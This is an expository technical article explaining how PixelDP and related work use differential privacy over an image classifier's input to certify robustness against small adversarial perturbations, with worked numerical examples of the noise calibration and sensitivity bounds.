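# Differential privacy over a classifier's input as a certified defense against adversarial examples

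## Adversarial examples, certificates and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means for a computation to reveal little about any single record in its input. Computer scientists devised it to protect people whose data are in a database. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues at Columbia University (2018) applied it to image classifiers, treating one image as the database and its pixels as the records. They added enough random noise to make a classifier's output differentially private with respect to those pixels, then used the privacy guarantee to prove that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the classifier's answer. Their method, PixelDP, was the first defense with a proof of robustness to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs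 in 1,000 classes used to test large image classifiers.

### Adversarial examples and their size

An image classifier f takes a list x of pixel brightness values and computes a score between 0 and 1 for every possible label. The scores add up to 1, and f returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that the classifier gives it a different label. If e is the change, or perturbation, the attack succeeds when f(x + e) ≠ f(x). For example, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

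To prove anything about "slight" changes one has to put a number on them. The usual choice is a p-norm:

‖e‖_p = (|e_1|^p + … + |e_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The 0-norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many pixels changed. The sticker is small in the 0-norm because it replaces only a few pixels. A change in the lighting alters every pixel a little, so it is large in the 0-norm and small in the ∞-norm.

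*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the size of a perturbation by how much it can change an image's pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, from black to white, or ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. (Changing k pixels by the same amount c gives a 2-norm of c√k.) Spread evenly over all 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 color image, a perturbation of the same size changes each value by about half a step, too little for anyone to see.

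The choice of norm matters because a guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. The one-pixel change above has size 1 in all four norms. The thousand-pixel change also has a 2-norm of 1, but its 1-norm is about 32 and its ∞-norm about 0.03. Norms are also not a good measure of some attacks, such as warping the image, that change many pixel values by a lot while the picture still looks the same.

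### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most early defenses were what Lecuyer and colleagues call best-effort, meaning that their designers tried the attacks they knew of and reported that the defense held. Usually somebody then found a better attack. One group proposed a training method called distillation as a defense, and another group broke it. A third group argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter in the real world because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the picture, but others then built adversarial examples that survive both changes.

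Among best-effort defenses, adversarial training has the best record. The developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the right label for the inputs that fooled it. The version by Madry and colleagues was still unbroken in 2018, but the method gives no proof that any particular prediction is robust. In theory, each training step requires the worst possible perturbation. Finding it is NP-hard for the common type of network that Madry's group used, so in practice the developer runs an ordinary attack and hopes it is close to the worst. According to Cohen and colleagues, one can say at most that a specific attack failed to change such a classifier's prediction.

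For a given input x, a certified defense produces a certified radius R and a proof that no perturbation of x smaller than R can change the prediction. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct, so a misclassified image can also have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For example, if a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 test images correctly and 450 of those 700 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 45%. No perturbation smaller than 0.5 can reduce its accuracy on the 1,000 images below 45%. At r = 0, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

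Certification methods are either exact or conservative. An exact method determines whether any perturbation of size r changes the label. A conservative method, such as PixelDP, either proves that no such perturbation exists or gives no result, and it may give no result even when none exists. Its certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the true radius and can be much smaller.

Neither exact nor conservative methods reached ImageNet before PixelDP. Exact methods hand the whole network to a constraint solver or an integer program. A year later, Cohen and colleagues still knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Some conservative methods bound how fast the network's output can change anywhere, but this bound is very loose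 for an expressive network. Others compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every value a perturbed input could produce. These methods depend on the details of the architecture, so a new type of layer requires new mathematics. For the strongest certified defense that Lecuyer and colleagues could compare with, the largest released model had two convolutional layers and one small fully connected layer, and was trained on pictures of house numbers. Its designers had described parts of the approach as "completely infeasible" on ImageNet.

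All of these methods analyze the network's internals, which is why they have trouble with large networks. A proof that treated the network as a black box would not depend on its size, and differential privacy makes such a proof possible.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was defined in 2006. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the updated version of the founding paper, starts from a trusted curator who holds a database and wants to publish statistics from it without exposing anyone in it. The curator can promise that whether any one person takes part makes almost no difference to the published results. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but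 they would have risen whether or not that smoker took part, so on this view the study has not leaked anything about the smoker. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have adopted the technique, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

Formally, let A be a randomized computation and ρ a distance between inputs. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to ρ if, for every two inputs d and d′ with ρ(d, d′) ≤ 1 and every set S of possible outputs,

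P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

The choice of ρ determines which inputs are neighbors, namely those at distance 1 or less. For databases, ρ is normally the number of records in which they differ. The parameter ε ≥ 0 limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small excess over that limit. If both are 0, the probabilities must be equal, so the output doesn't depend on the input and is useless. The case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. The inequality also holds with d and d′ swapped, since it covers every ordered pair of neighbors.

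The probabilities in the definition come only from the noise inside A. The definition contains no assumption about how likely any input is, and it must hold for every pair of neighbors. This requirement is hard for a statistician to meet, but it suits adversarial settings because an attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random.

For example, suppose 130 people in a hospital database have a certain disease. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most 1. The hospital adds random noise from the Laplace distribution with scale λ = 10 and publishes the result. The distribution has density (1/(2λ))·exp(−|y|/λ) at y and standard deviation √2 λ, here about 14. If one patient with the disease had stayed out of the database, the hospital would have added the noise to 129 instead. The chance of an answer above 135 is 30.3% with that patient and 27.4% without, a ratio of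 1.105, or e^0.1. No other set of answers gives a larger ratio, because shifting the density by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/λ). The published count is therefore differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and someone who sees it can hardly tell whether that patient was in the database.

### Sensitivity and noise

How much noise a computation needs depends on how strongly its result reacts to the input. The sensitivity Δ of a function g is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input:

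Δ = max over x ≠ x′ of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p

Sensitivity can use different norms for the input (p) and the output (q). A count has sensitivity 1, while an average has much less. In *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) give the example of the mean age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can shift this mean by at most 0.01 years, so Laplace noise of scale 0.02 is enough for ε = 0.5. The published mean is then within about 0.06 years of the true mean 95% of the time.

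If neighbors lie up to a distance r apart, g can differ between them by at most Δr. Two standard recipes turn this into noise. The Laplace mechanism adds independent Laplace noise to each coordinate of g(x), with

λ = Δr / ε

where Δ uses the 1-norm for the output. It gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy, by the argument just made for the count. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation

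σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δr / ε

where Δ uses the 2-norm for the output. It gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε ≤ 1. That condition is a real restriction, since for large enough ε the formula prescribes too little noise. The factor in front is about 2.5 at δ = 0.05 and 4.8 at δ = 0.00001, so a much smaller δ costs only moderately more noise. The attraction of the Gaussian version is the 2-norm. When a thousand outputs each move a little, their joint change can be 32 in the 1-norm and only 1 in the 2-norm, as in the pixel example above.

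What follows relies mainly on two properties of the definition. The first, post-processing, is that any computation on a private output keeps the same privacy guarantee if it doesn't access the input again. Suppose h is applied to the output of A. The result lies in a set S exactly when the output of A lies in the set of values that h maps into S, and the privacy inequality already holds for every set of outputs of A. This argument works for any h, from division by two to a neural network with a hundred layers.

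The other property is group privacy, which extends the guarantee from neighbors to inputs further apart. If two databases differ in k records, one can be turned into the other in k steps, each changing one record. Applying the inequality at each step multiplies the factors, so a purely private computation with parameter ε satisfies the same bound with kε. In the hospital example, removing five patients instead of one can shift the probabilities by a factor of up to e^0.5, about 1.65. When δ > 0, the allowances also accumulate, so two steps give a factor of e^(2ε) and an allowance of (1 + e^ε)δ. For the two noise mechanisms, the formulas give the result directly, without the chain of steps. At fixed noise, doubling r doubles ε and leaves δ unchanged, provided that ε stays at or below 1 in the Gaussian case.

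### The image as the database

Nothing in the definition requires the input to be a database. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics*, made this explicit with what is now called metric differential privacy. They took an arbitrary set of secrets with a distance d on it and required that

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(d(x, x′)) · P(A(x′) ∈ S)

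for every pair x, x′. The ordinary pure definition is the case where d is ε times the number of differing records. One of their examples is location. A phone user may not mind disclosing that they are in Paris and not in New York, but may well mind disclosing where in Paris, so nearby places should be hard to tell apart and distant ones need not be. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues credit earlier work with the general idea, including a proposal to define fair classification as treating similar people similarly, which is already quite close to robustness. A later survey, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy*, follows the idea into location services, text analysis and image processing.

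PixelDP rests on one more substitution, with the δ put back in:

| Privacy of a database | PixelDP |
|---|---|
| A database | One image x |
| A record | A pixel |
| Two databases that differ in one record | Two images within distance r of each other in a p-norm |
| A published statistic | The classifier's scores for the labels |
| One person's data barely affect the statistic | A small perturbation barely affects the scores |

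Differential privacy applies almost literally to attacks measured in the 0-norm, because altering one pixel corresponds to changing one record. The metric version of the definition covers the other norms.

Lecuyer and colleagues use differential privacy because it is a well-developed theory of computations whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. They want stable predictions and are not trying to hide the image, which the attacker usually knows perfectly well. Their guarantee is input-level differential privacy, which concerns the features of one test image. It does not protect the people whose data trained the classifier. Protecting them would take training-level differential privacy. *Inference Privacy* (2024), by contrast, uses a closely related guarantee, also for inputs within a set radius at prediction time, to keep those inputs private.

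Protecting personal data requires a much smaller δ than certifying a classifier does. People who guard personal data keep δ far below one divided by the number of records, because δ can amount to the chance of exposing somebody. Lecuyer and colleagues ran their main experiments with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, on images with up to 268,203 values. A δ that large would be reckless for medical records, but in a classifier it exposes no one. It does increase the lead that the top label needs over the runner-up for the prediction to be certified.

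## How a privacy guarantee limits the change in a prediction

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any set of outputs can change between neighboring inputs. A classifier's label depends on its scores, so a certificate needs a limit on how much the scores can change. Lecuyer and colleagues first show that the average of a differentially private score is nearly the same for neighboring inputs. They then calculate how far the top label's average score must exceed every other label's to guarantee that it remains the highest for all neighboring inputs.

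Let A be a randomized scoring function. Given an image x, it draws noise, runs the network and outputs a score A_k(x) between 0 and 1 for every label k. Assume that A is (ε, δ)-differentially private for images within distance r of each other in some p-norm. The expected score E(A_k(x)) is the average of A_k(x) over all possible draws of the noise, and PixelDP returns the label with the highest expected score. (In x + e, the letter e stands for the perturbation. In e^ε it is the number 2.718…)

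### The expected score is stable

Suppose that a private output A(x) always lies between 0 and b. Then for every perturbation e of size at most r,

E(A(x)) ≤ e^ε · E(A(x + e)) + bδ

Lecuyer and colleagues call this the expected output stability bound, and describe it as rather obvious, although they knew of nobody who had stated it before. The proof writes the average as an area. For a quantity that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold t, the probability of exceeding t:

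E(A(x)) = ∫₀ᵇ P(A(x) > t) dt

For example, a score that is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time exceeds every threshold below 0.2 with probability 1 and every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.5. The area under the curve of these probabilities is 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.5, which is the average score.

The outputs above a threshold t form a set, so the privacy inequality applies to them:

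P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x + e) > t) + δ

Integrating both sides from 0 to b gives E(A(x)) on the left and e^ε · E(A(x + e)) as the first term on the right. The constant δ integrates to bδ, which equals δ for classification scores because b is 1.

Since x and x + e are neighbors in either order, the bound also holds with the two swapped. Together, the two versions confine the expected score of the perturbed image to the range from

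(E(A(x)) − δ) / e^ε  to  e^ε · E(A(x)) + δ

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, an expected score of 0.8 cannot fall below 0.455, and an expected score of 0.1 cannot rise above 0.215. These limits hold for all perturbations of size up to r. Computing them requires only the expected scores of the image x, without any search for attacks.

### When the label survives

Say k is the top label for x. In the worst case, an attack pushes the expected score of k down to its lower limit and the score of the strongest rival up to its upper limit. The label survives even this if

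(E(A_k(x)) − δ) / e^ε > e^ε · max_{i≠k} E(A_i(x)) + δ

Multiplying both sides by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the robustness condition:

E(A_k(x)) > e^(2ε) · max_{i≠k} E(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^ε)δ

The factor e^(2ε) is the product of two factors of e^ε, one because the top label's score can fall and one because the rival's can rise. In the last term, the 1 accounts for the δ that the top label can lose, and the e^ε accounts for the δ that the rival can gain, which the multiplication scaled by e^ε.

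For an image whose top label has an expected score of 0.8 and whose runner-up has 0.1, the condition works out as follows:

| ε | δ | Lower limit, top label | Upper limit, runner-up | Right side of the condition | Is 0.8 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.276 | 0.322 | 0.925 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.455 | 0.215 | 0.404 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.291 | 0.282 | 0.776 | Yes |

At δ = 0.05, this image passes for every ε below about 0.92. When the noise stays fixed, ε grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so the limit on ε determines a certified radius. If the Gaussian noise gives ε = 0.5 for perturbations of size 0.1, the certified radius of this image is about 0.18.

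The condition is hard to meet. PixelDP's main experiments use ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. At these values, if an image's whole score is split between two labels, the top label must score more than 0.90 to meet the condition. With ε = 0.5 and the same δ, it must score more than 0.77.

PixelDP is conservative, so an image that fails the test isn't necessarily vulnerable. In the first row of the table, the two limits overlap, but there may be no attack that reaches either. The proof also treats the two labels separately, even though the perturbation that lowers the top label's score most may not be the one that raises the rival's score most. The condition later turned out to be quite loose for Gaussian noise.

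The condition depends only on the network's expected scores and the two privacy parameters. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply it unchanged to vision transformers, a type of image classifier not yet in use when PixelDP appeared. They note that the certificate doesn't depend on how the network was trained. Any training method that widens the gap between the scores therefore raises certified accuracy without changing the proof. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) also proves the condition by applying the lemma once in each direction.

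### Why the classifier needs noise

An ordinary network returns the same scores every time it processes the same image. Such a network cannot be private unless it returns the same scores for all images. To see this, suppose that its scores for two neighboring images x and x′ differ, and let S contain only the scores for x. The probability of S is then 1 for x and 0 for x′, so the privacy inequality becomes

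1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

This forces δ = 1, which makes the guarantee trivial because every probability is at most 1. A private network without noise must therefore give identical scores to all neighbors. Any two images are connected by steps of size r or less, so the network must give identical scores to all images.

The amount of noise has to match the sensitivity of whatever it is added to. Yan and colleagues added noise after their network's first attention block, a layer that combines information from different parts of the image. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, accuracy stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they added, because the network had adapted to the noise during training. But they had no bound on the sensitivity at that point in the network, so they had no ε to put into the condition and could not certify any predictions.

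### The average is stable but not private

PixelDP's final answer is the label with the highest expected score. This answer contains no randomness, so by the argument above it can't be differentially private, and Lecuyer and colleagues don't claim that it is. Post-processing doesn't make it private, because that rule covers computations on one private output, and each further noisy run reads the image again. If the goal were to protect personal data, every run would count as a further loss of privacy, and the simplest accounting rule would multiply ε by 300 for 300 runs.

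PixelDP can ignore the privacy lost through repeated queries. In the hospital example, someone who could repeatedly ask for the noisy count would find the true count of 130 by averaging the answers, and the patient would lose their privacy. But a certificate only requires the average to be stable, and removing that patient would change it from 130 to 129.

The certificate also doesn't apply to a single noisy run. The lemma allows any bounded score, so suppose each run gives one label a score of 1 and the others 0. The expected scores are then the labels' probabilities. If the top label has probability 0.8 and its closest rival 0.1, one run in five returns a label other than the top one even without an attack. Under an attack with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the lemma guarantees only that the top label's probability is at least 45.5% and that each rival's is at most 21.5%. A single run can therefore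 easily return the wrong label, even though the most probable label is certain to stay the same. In practice, PixelDP has to estimate the expected scores from a limited number of runs, which introduces a small chance of error.

### What δ does to a certificate

A certificate with δ = 0.05 is not wrong 5% of the time, though readers might infer this from what δ means for a database.

A scoring function that is purely private in 95% of its runs and gives the attacker full control of the scores in the other 5% satisfies the definition with δ = 0.05. The failures affect 5% of the runs on every image, not every run on 5% of the images. A failed run can lower the top label's score from 1 to 0 at most, so the failures lower its average by at most 0.05. They can raise a rival's average by at most the same amount. The term (1 + e^ε)δ allows for both effects, so if the condition holds for the true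 expected scores, the predicted label is certain not to change. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that the only uncertainty in their certificates comes from estimating those scores.

In the table above, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 at ε = 1 is enough for the image to pass. The Gaussian recipe then requires about 22% more noise for the same r, which may lower the top label's score, so a smaller δ isn't always better. With Laplace noise, δ is 0 and the condition depends only on the ratio of the two scores. At ε = 1, the top label's score must be more than 7.4 times the runner-up's.

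### Outputs that can be negative

The lemma requires outputs that are never negative. A function that always returns −1 is perfectly private, since its output doesn't depend on the input, but with ε = 1 and δ = 0 the lemma's inequality would become −1 ≤ −2.72, which is false. An earlier version of the PixelDP paper contained an incorrect claim about outputs that can be negative, which Lecuyer and colleagues corrected in an appendix to the final version. The mistake didn't affect their classification results, where scores lie between 0 and 1, but it matters for regression, where a network predicts a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a label.

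The corrected lemma splits the output into a positive part A₊ = max(0, A) and a negative part A₋ = −min(0, A), so that A = A₊ − A₋. Neither part is ever negative, so the original argument works for each of them. If the output lies between a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0, the result is

E(A(x + e)) ≤ e^ε · E(A₊(x)) − e^(−ε) · E(A₋(x)) + (b + e^(−ε)|a|)δ

E(A(x + e)) ≥ e^(−ε) · E(A₊(x)) − e^ε · E(A₋(x)) − (e^(−ε)b + |a|)δ

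The certificate is now an interval. Suppose a network predicts steering angles between −30 and 30 degrees, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Its average prediction for some image is 10 degrees. If the noisy predictions are never negative, no permitted attack can move the average outside the range from 5.6 to 17.0 degrees. If the same average comes from a positive part of 12 and a negative part of 2, the range is wider, from 3.5 to 19.1 degrees. The range depends on both parts, so one has to estimate them separately.

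If the output is unbounded, δ must be 0, which requires Laplace noise. Alternatively, the developer can clip the output to a wide range and choose a small δ. Lecuyer and colleagues say the method also works for classifiers that return several top labels, and for inputs other than images, such as the word frequencies of a text, if a p-norm measures change in those inputs meaningfully.

### Robustness as closeness of output distributions

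PixelDP uses privacy to bound expected scores. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, start from a more general question, namely what it means for a randomized classifier to be robust at all. They describe such a classifier as a mapping M from each input to a probability distribution over outputs. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which one label has probability 1. They then choose some measure D of the difference between two distributions and call M robust at size r, with parameters ε and γ, if

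P_x( some e with ‖e‖ ≤ r gives D(M(x + e), M(x)) > ε ) ≤ γ

The outer probability is over inputs drawn from the data, so at most a fraction γ of inputs have a perturbation of size r or less that moves the output distribution by more than ε.

What this definition requires depends on D. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Keeping it at or below δ for all neighbors is the same as (0, δ)-differential privacy, and with ε = 0 the robustness condition simply requires the top label to lead by more than 2δ. Pinot and colleagues consider this distance the most natural one for classification, but hard to compute. They mainly work with the Rényi divergence of order α, which for distributions P and Q over labels y is

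D_α(P, Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_y Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^α

The Rényi divergence between P and Q increases with its order α. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y), and pure differential privacy is a bound on that ratio. A bound on the Rényi divergence also implies a bound on the total variation distance. The Rényi bound still holds after post-processing, so the noise can be added at any layer of the network.

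Pinot and colleagues prove that noise from the exponential family gives this kind of robustness. The exponential family consists of distributions whose log density has the form θ·t(z) − u(θ) + k(z), where z is the noise value and θ a parameter. A perturbation of size r shifts the noisy quantity by at most Δr. If t and k change by a limited amount over such a shift, so does the log density, and the limit on the log density's change serves as ε. For Laplace noise the log density is −|z|/λ plus a constant, which gives ε = Δr/λ, as before.

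Gaussian noise belongs to the family but needs a separate proof. Its log density, −z²/(2σ²) plus a constant, gets steeper away from the center, so a fixed shift can change it by an arbitrarily large amount. The Rényi divergence is still finite for every finite α, and the bound is ε = αΔ²r²/(2σ²). The increasing steepness is also why the Gaussian mechanism, unlike the Laplace mechanism, requires δ > 0.

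Pinot and colleagues apply these bounds to the noisy network itself, which draws noise once and answers. PixelDP instead builds a new classifier from the network's averages. For the noisy network, they show that an attack can reduce accuracy by at most

1 − e^(−ε) · E_x( e^(−H(M(x))) )

where H is the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. This bound is weak. If ε = 0, no attack changes anything, yet for a network that always divides its probability 80/10/10 among three labels the formula allows a loss of 47 percentage points.

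The later paper does better. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, show that if the total variation distance stays at or below ε, an attack costs at most ε in accuracy. The reason is that the wrong labels form a set of outputs, and the probability of a set can't change by more than this distance. For Gaussian noise added to the image, the distance is at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A perturbation half as large as σ therefore costs at most 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, their networks reached 82% accuracy, with 45% guaranteed against perturbations with a 2-norm of 0.5. (Brightness runs from −1 to 1 here, so this corresponds to 0.25 on PixelDP's scale from 0 to 1.)

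Measured accuracy under attack was higher than the theory guaranteed. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a strong 2-norm attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended network from 95.8% to 3.4%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 52.3%. The attacker averaged over 80 draws of noise at every step. Pinot and colleagues concede that averaging over many more draws would make the attack stronger, so these figures are less reliable than the guarantee.

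In the short note *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) compare their definition of robustness with Rényi differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence between the outputs for neighboring inputs. It follows directly from the definitions that the two coincide when γ = 0, except that robustness may ignore inputs that have probability zero in the data. They conclude that noise mechanisms developed for privacy can serve as defenses, and suggest that tools for testing robustness could also test claims of privacy. Conversely, *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certified robustness to protect the privacy of inputs at prediction time.

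This equivalence concerns output distributions and doesn't by itself certify a label. If the top two labels have nearly equal probabilities, a small change in the distribution can reverse their order. Certifying the prediction for a particular image therefore also requires a large enough gap between their probabilities, and PixelDP's robustness condition checks for this gap.

### An earlier version in fair classification

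The idea of imposing a privacy-like condition on single predictions is older than PixelDP. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted classifiers to treat similar people similarly, for example when a bank decides which credit card to advertise to a visitor to its website. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy

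D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. One of their choices for D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. The requirement is then the same as the metric differential privacy that Chatzikokolakis and colleagues formulated two years later. Dwork and colleagues recognized the connection. They showed that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which x and y are databases and d is ε times the number of records in which they differ. They also showed that the condition survives post-processing.

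This work already made predictions differentially private with respect to the input, but it did not address adversarial examples. A regulator or civil rights organization was supposed to supply the distance d. Among the classifiers that satisfied the condition, a linear program found the one with the smallest expected loss. Each person received an outcome drawn at random from their distribution, so two identical applicants could receive different offers. Lecuyer and colleagues instead averaged over the randomness, which allowed them to prove that a small change to the input leaves the final decision unchanged.

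## Where the noise goes and how much is needed

The robustness condition applies only if the classifier's scores are differentially private. PixelDP makes them private by adding random noise at a single layer. If g is everything the network does before the noise and h everything it does afterwards, the undefended network computes h(g(x)) and the PixelDP network computes

A(x) = h(g(x) + Z)

where Z contains one independent random value for each output of g. With enough noise for the sensitivity of g, the noisy values g(x) + Z are differentially private. By post-processing, the scores are then equally private, whatever h does.

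This argument fails if h receives anything about the image other than g(x) + Z. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers and add them back in later. A skip connection that starts before the noise and ends after it would give h noiseless features of the image, so Lecuyer and colleagues rule such connections out. Those that start after the noise don't break the argument, so PixelDP also works with residual networks, which have skip connections throughout.

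### From an attack bound to an amount of noise

Before training, the designer chooses the norm and the size r of the perturbations to defend against. Lecuyer and colleagues call r the construction attack bound. The formulas for the Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms turn it into an amount of noise. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and a sensitivity of 1, the Gaussian formula becomes

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/0.05)) · r ≈ 2.54 r

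For the four attack bounds in the PixelDP experiments, this gives:

| Attack bound r (2-norm) | Noise σ |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 2.54 |

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so for noise added directly to the pixels, a σ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Doubling the sensitivity or halving ε doubles the required noise.

On a 299 by 299 color image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a 2-norm of about 129, roughly 1,300 times the attack bound of 0.1. But only the noise along the direction of the perturbation helps to hide it, and that component has a standard deviation of 0.25, or 2.5 times the bound. The attacker can choose any direction, so the noise has to cover all of them. A classifier can still recognize the picture because neighboring pixels tend to be similar, and averaging across them removes much of the noise.

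Against 1-norm perturbations, the Laplace mechanism needs a scale of λ = r at the same ε and sensitivity, which is a standard deviation of 1.41 r. That is less noise, but a 1-norm bound covers far fewer perturbations than a 2-norm bound of the same size.

### Noise on the pixels

The simplest place to add the noise is the image itself. Then g returns its input unchanged, so its sensitivity is 1 for both 1-norm perturbations with Laplace noise and 2-norm perturbations with Gaussian noise. Training can't change this sensitivity because no weights come before the noise.

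### Noise after the first layer

The first layer of an image classifier is usually linear, which means that it multiplies the input by a matrix W of learned weights and perhaps adds a constant. The constant cancels when one compares two inputs, so g(x) − g(x′) = W(x − x′). The sensitivity is therefore the most that W can stretch any vector, and mathematicians call this quantity a matrix norm. PixelDP uses three of them:

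‖W‖₁→₁ = max over columns j of Σ_i |W_ij|

‖W‖₁→₂ = max over columns j of √(Σ_i W_ij²)

‖W‖₂→₂ = the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW

The first number in each subscript is the norm used for the perturbation, and the second is the norm used for the resulting change in the layer's output. The first two formulas use columns because column j gives the effect of input value j on the outputs, and an attacker whose perturbation has a limited 1-norm does best by changing only one input value. With a limited 2-norm, changing several values at once can be better.

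For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs whose matrix has the columns (3, 4) and (0, 5). At ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and an attack bound of 0.1, the three cases are:

| Perturbation | Noise | Sensitivity of the layer | Noise required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | Laplace | 3 + 4 = 7 | λ = 0.70 |
| 1-norm | Gaussian | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | σ = 1.27 |
| 2-norm | Gaussian | √45 ≈ 6.71 | σ = 1.70 |

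In the last row, the worst perturbation changes both inputs equally, and the effects add up in the second output.

Perturbations measured in the ∞-norm are harder to handle because computing the exact matrix norm is intractable. Lecuyer and colleagues instead use two bounds that they concede are crude, √n · ‖W‖₂→₂ and √m · ‖W‖_∞→∞, where n is the number of inputs, m is the number of outputs, and ‖W‖_∞→∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. For a large image, √n is over 500, and the noise grows by the same factor.

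Most image classifiers begin with a convolution, a layer that slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A convolution is also linear, so it can be written as a large matrix that is mostly zeros. Lecuyer and colleagues assume that each column of this matrix contains every weight for one input channel, such as red. This is correct if the grids move one pixel at a time, because each pixel is then multiplied by every weight. If they move in larger steps, each pixel is multiplied by only some of the weights, so summing over all of them overestimates the sensitivity.

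Yan and colleagues found that the overestimate can ruin a vision transformer. The network's first layer, the patch embedding, cuts the image into small squares and applies the same linear map to each. If the squares are 4 by 4 pixels, each pixel occupies one of 16 positions and is multiplied only by the weights for that position, but the PixelDP formula adds up the weights for all 16. In one trained network the formula gave a sensitivity of 14 when the true value was 1. Training scales the weights down until the formula gives 1, which weakens the signal much more than privacy requires while the noise stays the same.

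Yan and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise for an attack bound of 0.03. Accuracy was 28.9% with the PixelDP formula and 70.8% with the exact 1→1 norm, compared with 92.9% for a network without noise. When they limited the largest singular value instead, accuracy rose to 85.5%. But the standard privacy proof for Laplace noise needs a bound on the 1-norm of the change in the layer's output, and a limit on the singular values only bounds its 2-norm. Converting one into the other would have required about 111 times as much noise. Yan and colleagues adapted a more recent result to show that, for a sensitivity of 1, Laplace noise of scale λ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

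ε = r²/(2λ²) + (r/λ) · √(2 ln(1/δ))

regardless of the number of outputs. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise must have a standard deviation of 3.73 r, about one and a half times what the Gaussian mechanism needs. Gaussian noise is therefore still the better choice against 2-norm perturbations.

### Noise deeper in the network

Adding the noise later in the network requires a bound on the combined sensitivity of the layers before it. If one function follows another, the sensitivity of the pair is at most the product of the two sensitivities. The most common nonlinear step, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has a sensitivity of 1, so a linear layer followed by ReLU is no more sensitive than the linear layer alone.

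The product of the layers' sensitivities is often far too high a bound, because it assumes that the worst perturbation for one layer is also the worst for the next. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a sensitivity of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true sensitivity is 1. The bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Ten layers with a sensitivity of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, so the noise has to be 1,024 times as strong as for a sensitivity of 1.

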